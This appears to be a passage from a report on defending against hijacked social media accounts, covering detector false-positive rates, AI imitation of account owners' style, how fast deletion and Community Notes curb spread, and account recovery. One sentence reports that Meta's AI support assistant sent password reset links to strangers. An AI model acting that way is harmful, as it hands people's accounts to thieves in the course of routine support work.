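The share of correct alerts is low because hijacking is rare. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 are hijacked, and a detector catches 90% of the hijacked ones. The next table shows how the share of correct alerts depends on the false positive rate.

| False positive rate per account | Hijacked accounts caught | Innocent accounts flagged | Alerts that are correct |
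|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9,000 | 20 million | 0.04% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 1 million | 0.9% |
| 0.14% | 9,000 | 140,000 | 6% |
| 4 per million | 9,000 | 400 | 96% |

Where one account in 10,000 is hijacked, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts will flag 111 of them for every hijacked account it catches. For most alerts to be correct, the false positive rate must be lower than the share of accounts that are hijacked.

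The last row resembles the result of Ho and colleagues, but their figure is per email, and an account sends many emails. The 92 organisations had about 228,000 mailboxes in total. If each of the 316 false alarms concerned a different mailbox, about 0.14% of mailboxes had a false alarm over four months, as in the third row. Even so, 23% of the detector's alerts were correct, compared with 6% in that row, because attacks were about five times as common per mailbox as hijacked accounts are in this example.

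Checking how many hijacked accounts a user follows can make a detector's alerts more accurate. In the Twitter data that Thomas and colleagues collected, the risk of hijacking was 1% for users who followed 20 hijacked accounts and 0.1% for users who followed one. If a platform ran the detector from the second row only on users with the 1% risk, about 48% of its alerts would be correct, compared with about 8% for users with the 0.1% risk. The detector is therefore much more useful during a known outbreak than for routine checks of everyone.

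### When AI imitates the owner

An attacker can ask a language model to write like the account's owner, which makes a change of style less useful as a warning. This would have little direct effect on the detectors above, because they rely mostly on signals other than text. Language and topic account for only 13% of the weight in COMPA's Twitter version, and the Facebook version uses neither. Typical phishing words account for 6% of the weight in the detector by Ho and colleagues, and SynchroTrap doesn't examine text.

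COMPA's grouping of similar posts would suffer more, because it relies on attackers repeating four consecutive words or a link, and AI makes it easy to word the same claim differently for each account. Egele and colleagues say that other measures of similarity could replace theirs. A platform could group posts by the claim they make, but each group would then contain more honest posts about the same news, so the platform would have to rely more on the check of each account's habits.

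Software can still distinguish many AI imitations from the real author's writing. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite messages in the style of real people, using samples of their emails, texts or tweets. Six programs that judge whether two texts have the same author rejected most of the imitations. Their confidence was highest for imitated tweets and lowest for emails. One likely reason is that the model used a wider range of words than real people, who tend to repeat themselves.

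*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six newer models on 100 Amazon reviewers. Five passed as the real author in no more than 2.5% of attempts. Gemini 3 Pro passed in 32.5%, largely because it copied sentences from the samples. A platform could check for such copying by comparing a new post with the account's old ones. People whose style varied little were easier to imitate, so the regular habits that help COMPA protect a newspaper might also make its writing easier to copy.

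*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also concludes that models struggle to imitate everyday writers. But these models all date from January 2026 or earlier, and the tests used far more text than a typical false alert contains. The reviews were about 700 words long, and Zeng and Nini pooled about 500 words of tweets per author. A one-sentence warning about tap water gives a program little style to analyse. Both research teams add that imitations may still fool people even when software rejects them.

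Checking posts for signs of AI without comparing them to the owner's style has the same weakness as an AI label, because honest owners use AI too.

Using AI to imitate the owner's writing does not change the device or session the attacker is using. *AdaptAuth* (2025), a proposed login system, checks whether the account has used a device or browser before, how often that device has logged in successfully, and whether it holds a cookie (a small stored file) from an earlier session. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a similar comparison for company systems, which looks for a new device, a new application or an unusual hour. It argues that only a comparison with normal behaviour can reveal an attacker who has a valid password and uses ordinary tools. Researchers outside a platform can't see most of these signals, which is why COMPA used only public posts.

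A login from a new device is not enough evidence by itself that an account has been hijacked. If each owner on a platform with 100 million accounts replaced a device every three years, about 91,000 owners would log in from a new device each day. If attackers also hijacked 1,000 accounts a day, always from new devices, only about 1% of new-device logins would be theirs.

Combining signals helps separate hijacked accounts from innocent ones. Suppose every hijacker also messages an unusual set of people on the first day, while only 1% of honest owners with a new device do so. A platform that flagged only accounts showing both signals would flag 1,000 hijacked accounts and about 910 innocent ones. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) proposes a broader version, which compares many details of each login with the account's past so several small oddities can add up to an alert. Its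 examples are invented, so they don't show how often the method would work.

*You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) reports a small test of this kind of detection in an online game. The test compared each account's last five matches with the 20 before them, and caught eight of the ten accounts in which the researchers had introduced a change of behaviour. The threshold flagged 15% of accounts, which would mean 15 million alerts on a platform with 100 million accounts.

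Adding signals helps less when they tend to change together. An owner who buys a new phone may install a new app, log in from the shop and message people they haven't contacted for months to give them their new number.

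## Freezing accounts, deleting posts and correcting the record

Once staff at the newspaper or the platform know that an intruder posted the water warning, they can lock the account, delete the post and publish a denial. How much this helps depends largely on how many people have not yet seen the warning.

### How much a fast response can save

Views of a post come quickly at first and then tail off. A post's half-life, h, is the time it takes to collect half of its eventual views. If views decay at a constant rate, deleting the post t minutes after it appears prevents this share of its direct views:

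share prevented = 2^(−t / h)

With a half-life of 80 minutes, deletion after an hour prevents about 59% of direct views, and deletion after four hours prevents 12.5%.

The 80-minute figure comes from *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023), which recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets over eleven hours and again after a day. The median half-life was 79.5 minutes and the mean 131.6. New views peaked, on average, 72 seconds after posting.

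Real views don't decay at a constant rate, however. In a second sample, the typical tweet's view count grew 3.75-fold between minute 20 and the end of the first day. It therefore had about 27% of its first-day views after 20 minutes, while the formula predicts 16%. Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that new views arrive roughly in proportion to 1/t, which makes the total grow with the logarithm of time. A curve of that kind, fixed to reach half at 80 minutes and the full total at 24 hours (18 times as long), is:

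share already seen = 0.5 + 0.5 × ln(t / 80) / ln(18)

It gives 26% at 20 minutes, close to the measured figure, so it is probably the better guide.

| Post deleted after | Views prevented, constant decay | Views prevented, logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | 79% |
| 1 hour | 59% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 12.5% | 31% |
| 12 hours | 0.2% | 12% |

Deleting a post quickly prevents somewhat fewer views than the simple formula predicts, and deleting it late prevents more than predicted. Both curves are based on ordinary tweets, which had a median of seven views after half an hour, and a newspaper's posts may gain views at a different pace.

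How fast a response must be to matter varies a great deal between platforms. The next table applies the simple formula to post half-lives from *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (Graffius, 2026).

| Platform | Half-life | Still preventable after 1 hour | After 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 52 minutes | 45% | 4% |
| Facebook | 86 minutes | 62% | 14% |
| Reddit | 2.5 hours | 76% | 33% |
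| Instagram | 18 hours | 96% | 86% |
| LinkedIn | 23 hours | 97% | 89% |
| YouTube | 10.6 days | Almost 100% | 99% |

These half-lives measure likes, shares and comments rather than views, and estimates for the same platform differ. The 2023 edition of the same series put Twitter's half-life at 24 minutes, less than a third of what Pfeffer's team measured that year. For Facebook, Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025) reports a median of three hours on news and entertainment pages, twice the figure in the table. The order of the platforms is more reliable than the exact numbers. The YouTube figure describes ordinary videos, but a fake cryptocurrency livestream takes its victims' money while it is running, so the platform has at most hours to act.

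Deleting the original also prevents the reshares that later viewers would have made. If the newspaper's staff delete the water warning after an hour, about 45,000 of its 100,000 followers will have seen it. If early and late viewers are equally likely to reshare, total exposures fall in proportion, from 200,000 to about 90,000. If the staff delete it after four hours, the total is about 138,000.

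Views are a poor measure of harm when people act within minutes. Twitter suspended the Associated Press's account after 15 minutes, when an ordinary tweet would have received only about a fifth of its eventual views, but the stock market had already fallen.

### What each action reaches

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the account | New posts, replies and private messages | The false post, unless the platform also hides it |
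| Deleting the post | New views of the original and of plain reposts | Screenshots, copied text, private messages, payments and trades |
| Publishing a correction | Some of the belief and resharing among people who see it | Everyone who saw the false post but not the correction |

Freezing an account requires cancelling connected applications' permissions as well as changing the password, because those applications can otherwise keep posting.

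Freezing an account also stops its owner from posting, so the Associated Press could not use its suspended account to tell followers that the report was false. SEC staff could still log in to their agency's account, and they replaced the hijackers' post with a denial. A platform could let every victim publish a denial by ending all existing logins, hiding the false post, and then allowing a verified owner to post one notice while the account stays otherwise locked.

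Deleting a public post does not help contacts whom the hijacker messaged privately. It also does not reverse payments or trades, including trades that software placed automatically after reading the post. For a payment scam, blocking transfers to the attackers' addresses, as cryptocurrency companies did in 2020, may achieve more than deleting the post.

Copies are the hardest to reach. Schneider and Rizoiu, in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled a platform that removes a harmful post and each harmful post it inspires after the same delay. Here R counts the harmful posts that each one causes directly, and d is the share of those that appear before removal. The share of harmful posts avoided is then:

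R × (1 − d) / (1 − R × d)

If half of each post's copies appear before the platform removes it, removal prevents 33% of harmful posts when R is 0.5 and 82% when R is 0.9. Removal helps most with contagious posts because each copy prevented would have led to many more.

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from 2022 with the hashtags #climatescam and #americafirst. In the model, removal after 24 hours still avoided 29% and 13% of harmful posts, although the half-lives were about 7 and 14 minutes. Late removal helped because some reshares arrive very late. With a constant rate of decay, there would have been nothing left to prevent after a day. This assumes that the platform finds every copy. A screenshot of the water warning in a parents' WhatsApp group would stay up, since WhatsApp can't read the messages.

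### How quickly platforms act

Platforms usually remove posts too late to prevent most of their engagement. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, followed the Facebook pages of 2,551 American news publishers around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In the weeks before the attack, removed posts had stayed up for a median of 21 hours. The researchers used engagement with other posts on the same page to predict how much each removed post would have received, and estimated that removal had prevented 21.2% of it.

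The most popular posts stayed up longer. Only 61 of the 3,843 removed posts were viral, but they collected 45% of the engagement and stayed up for a median of 24 hours. After Facebook changed its rules on 11 January, it removed many older posts. Those it took down more than 30 hours after publication lost only 0.6% of their predicted engagement.

*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, covered 2.6 million posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian. It had similar results, estimating that removals prevented 24–30% of predicted engagement. Neither study is a good guide to how well deletion works at a well-run newsroom. The Capitol study checked each page once a day, so it could have missed a hijacker's post that staff deleted within minutes.

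Platforms can take far longer with illegal content. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the removal records that platforms must file under the EU's Digital Services Act to estimate average delays of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Platforms also report that they typically act within 24 hours of a complaint, so most of the delay probably comes before anyone complains. The owner of a hijacked account can complain as soon as the false post appears, which gives the platform a much better chance of acting in time.

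The same team simulated removal in SimSoM, the feed model described earlier. Removing posts after an average delay of less than about nine hours cut illegal content by 95–100%, while a one-day delay cut the number of people who saw it by only about 60%. The nine-hour result is too optimistic for a hijacked newspaper account. The model takes users' activity from daily averages, so it seems to advance one day at a time. A post with an average lifetime of nine hours would then have a 93% chance of disappearing before the next round of sharing (1 − e^(−24/9)), whereas real followers can share it the same day.

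### Notes from other users

If nobody removes the false post, other users can attach a correction through X's Community Notes. Two large studies found that these notes work well once they appear. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) compared the change in reposts for posts that received a note with the change for similar posts that did not. A note reduced later reposts by 61.2% on average, and the reduction grew from 36% in the first hour to 67% in the twelfth.

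Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared each of 6,757 posts that received a note with a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average matched the post's history before the note. Later reposts fell by 46.1%. X's own trial found that a note made individual users 25–34% less likely to like or repost misinformation. If a note reduces resharing by 30% at every step and R is 0.5, the cascade formula gives a 46% fall in later reposts. The close match is partly luck, since R varies from post to post.

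The notes have less effect on total spread because they appear late. Chuai's team found that they reduced all reposts, including those from before the note, by 14.9%, and Slaughter and colleagues found a reduction of 11.6%. Total views fell by only 5.5%. The median note in the larger study appeared 18.1 hours after the post, by which time an ordinary tweet has received about 95% of its first-day views. Misleading posts that attract notes circulate for longer, taking 6.25 hours on average to get half of their reposts. Chuai and colleagues estimate that showing every note two hours after the post would have cut total reposts by 52.3%.

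Most proposed Community Notes are never published. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes 9% of them, on average 26 hours after the post, and that Meta publishes 6% under its own version of the system. In the 2023 data, 16.9% of posts with a proposed note had one published. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours until someone wrote the first note and another 7.2 hours until raters reached a verdict.

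X has let people run AI systems that write notes since July 2025, which should shorten the wait for a note to be written but not the wait for enough ratings to publish it. Laprevotte argues that the wait for ratings is now the main bottleneck, because X's scoring system holds back notes with few ratings even when the ratings are good. His alternative would publish a note once its ratings were stronger, on every measure, than those of several notes X had already published. Replaying past ratings, he found that this would publish the notes both systems accept a median of 0.9 hours earlier, which is a small gain for a note that takes a day.

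*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared as ratings changed. Notes on verified users' posts were more likely to disappear. Chuai and colleagues found that notes were also less effective on posts from verified users and accounts with many followers, so the hijacked newspaper account is close to the worst case for notes.

A note needs support from people who usually disagree. That support should be easier to get for a note on a hijacked account than for one on a political claim, because few people have a political reason to defend a false warning about tap water. Raters still need evidence, which the newspaper could provide by stating on its website that the account has been hijacked.

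### A correction from the recovered account

Once staff have the account back, the newspaper can post its own denial to the same followers who got the false warning. The Community Notes studies covered corrections by other users, so they don't show whether the owner's correction works better, but one result gives some reason to think it does. After a note appeared, posts spread through shorter chains than other posts that grew by the same amount. Slaughter's team infers that notes have less effect on people who receive a post directly from its author than on people who receive it through reshares. Direct followers may therefore need to hear from the newspaper itself, while Ben, who got the warning from Ana, may respond more to a note.

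A correction posted from the same account can miss many of the people who saw the false post. Suppose each post from an account with 100,000 followers reaches a random 30% of them. A false warning would reach 30,000 people, and a single correction would reach only 9,000 of those. Three corrections posted at different times would reach about 19,700. The true overlap is probably larger because some followers read almost everything, but one correction is still unlikely to be enough.

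The denial also won't reach Ben unless Ana passes it on. The newspaper doesn't know who saw Ana's reshare, but the platform does, and could show the correction to every user who saw the false post, including people who don't follow the newspaper.

Followers may also wonder which of the two posts the hijacker wrote. If the intruder still has access, a message saying "we are back in control" could be another lie. Chipotle's hoax showed that even an account's real owner may make false claims about who controls it. A denial is more convincing if readers can check it somewhere the hijacker can't post.

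### Combining moderate measures

Each of these measures arrives late, misses some posts or has only a small effect. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues tested whether combining them helps, using tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 American election. They fitted a separate model to each of 454 bursts of sharing, about 10.5 million posts in total.

The model advances in five-minute steps. At each step, a hidden quantity called virality represents how visible a story is. Virality rises with the follower counts of the accounts that have just posted, falls as people lose interest, and sets the number of posts expected in the next step. The researchers then changed the model to represent each countermeasure and counted how many posts remained.

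| Measure | Fall in posts |
|---|---|
| Removing all posts on the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Removing all posts on the story after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Reducing virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Prompts that reduce sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Banning verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
| Stronger combination | 63.0% |

In the first three rows, the platform acts on every false story, which is unrealistic. In the modest combination, it slows the spread of only 5% of stories, by 10% after two hours, and removes a fifth of those after four hours. It also uses the 10% prompt, keeps earlier bans in place, and applies the three-strikes rule to verified accounts and those with over 100,000 followers.

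The combination works better than any single measure largely because each measure covers what the others miss. Prompts affect every story slightly, removal stops a few completely, and bans take away large audiences. The effects also multiply. The prompt leaves 73.6% of posts and the ban on verified accounts leaves 87.3%, so together they would leave about 64% if they acted independently, a 36% reduction before counting the other measures.

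The model applies the 10% slowdown at every five-minute step, so the reduction compounds. After an hour, the effect of an earlier post on virality would be down to 28% of its normal level (0.9¹²). A platform that only ranked a post 10% lower would probably slow its spread less.

No platform has tested the combination, and the researchers say a real trial would be impractical. *Understanding and countering the spread of conspiracy theories in social networks* simulated the spread of a 2020 conspiracy theory about 5G and also favoured combining measures. In that model, fact-checks worked best early, while deletion was moderately effective and depended less on timing.

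A hijacked account changes this calculation in several ways:

- A ban would punish the victim and remove the best channel for a correction. The newspaper would also have no earlier strikes against it. A temporary freeze has to take the place of the ban.
- The election stories usually grew over hours or days as many accounts joined in. The newspaper's first 100,000 exposures come from a single post, and prompts on resharing can't reduce them.
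- Removal is easier to justify. The platform doesn't need to decide whether the water is safe, only that the owner didn't write the post, and the owner wants it gone. It could therefore remove nearly every false post from a confirmed hijacking, not just a small fraction.

For the newspaper, quickly freezing the account and deleting the posts should therefore contain most of the spread, and the slower measures should target copies. The researchers expected the model to fail for stories with heavy news coverage, so it is a weak guide to the most dramatic hijackings.

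### Getting the account back

A platform should take less time to freeze an account than to return it to its owner, because a mistaken freeze silences someone for an hour, while a mistaken recovery gives the account to a thief. The fault in Meta's AI support assistant, which sent password reset links to strangers, shows the danger of making recovery too easy. A platform could therefore freeze an account on modest evidence but require strong proof of identity before reopening it.

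Even a freeze needs some proof, because a rival could otherwise silence the newspaper on election day by falsely reporting a hijacking. The newspaper can prepare by registering two or three people with the platform, each with a phone number that the account's settings don't show. Otherwise, a hijacker could change the contact details and receive the platform's questions.

The owner should then start by changing the password, ending other logins, cancelling app permissions, and checking the recovery email address and phone number, since a thief who has altered these can return later. Staff should save a copy of the false post before deleting it, because they may need it for the police or to quote in a correction. Many hijackings seem to end within a day, but the thief may still have access after the spam stops.

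The cousin's 90 contacts need a separate warning, because hijackers often use one account to steal others. They should ignore any link or request for money, and those who already followed a link should change their passwords. The owner can send the warning without the platform's help, and sending it early can keep people from losing their accounts later in the outbreak.

Owners who can't log in to a hijacked account need another way to warn its followers. SEC staff, for example, used the chair's personal account to deny the false bitcoin announcement 16 minutes before they corrected it on the hijacked account. An account linked to the first, as Facebook and Instagram accounts can be, is a poor backup because the same break-in could reach both.

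The newspaper could print the address of a status page in every edition and tell local radio stations and the water company which number to call. Readers who already know about the page can check a warning themselves, and journalists can check it before repeating it. Someone with 90 contacts can more simply agree with close family to confirm any request for money by calling a number they already have. The voice alone may not be enough proof, since AI can imitate it, but a hijacker who controls only the social media account won't answer the call.
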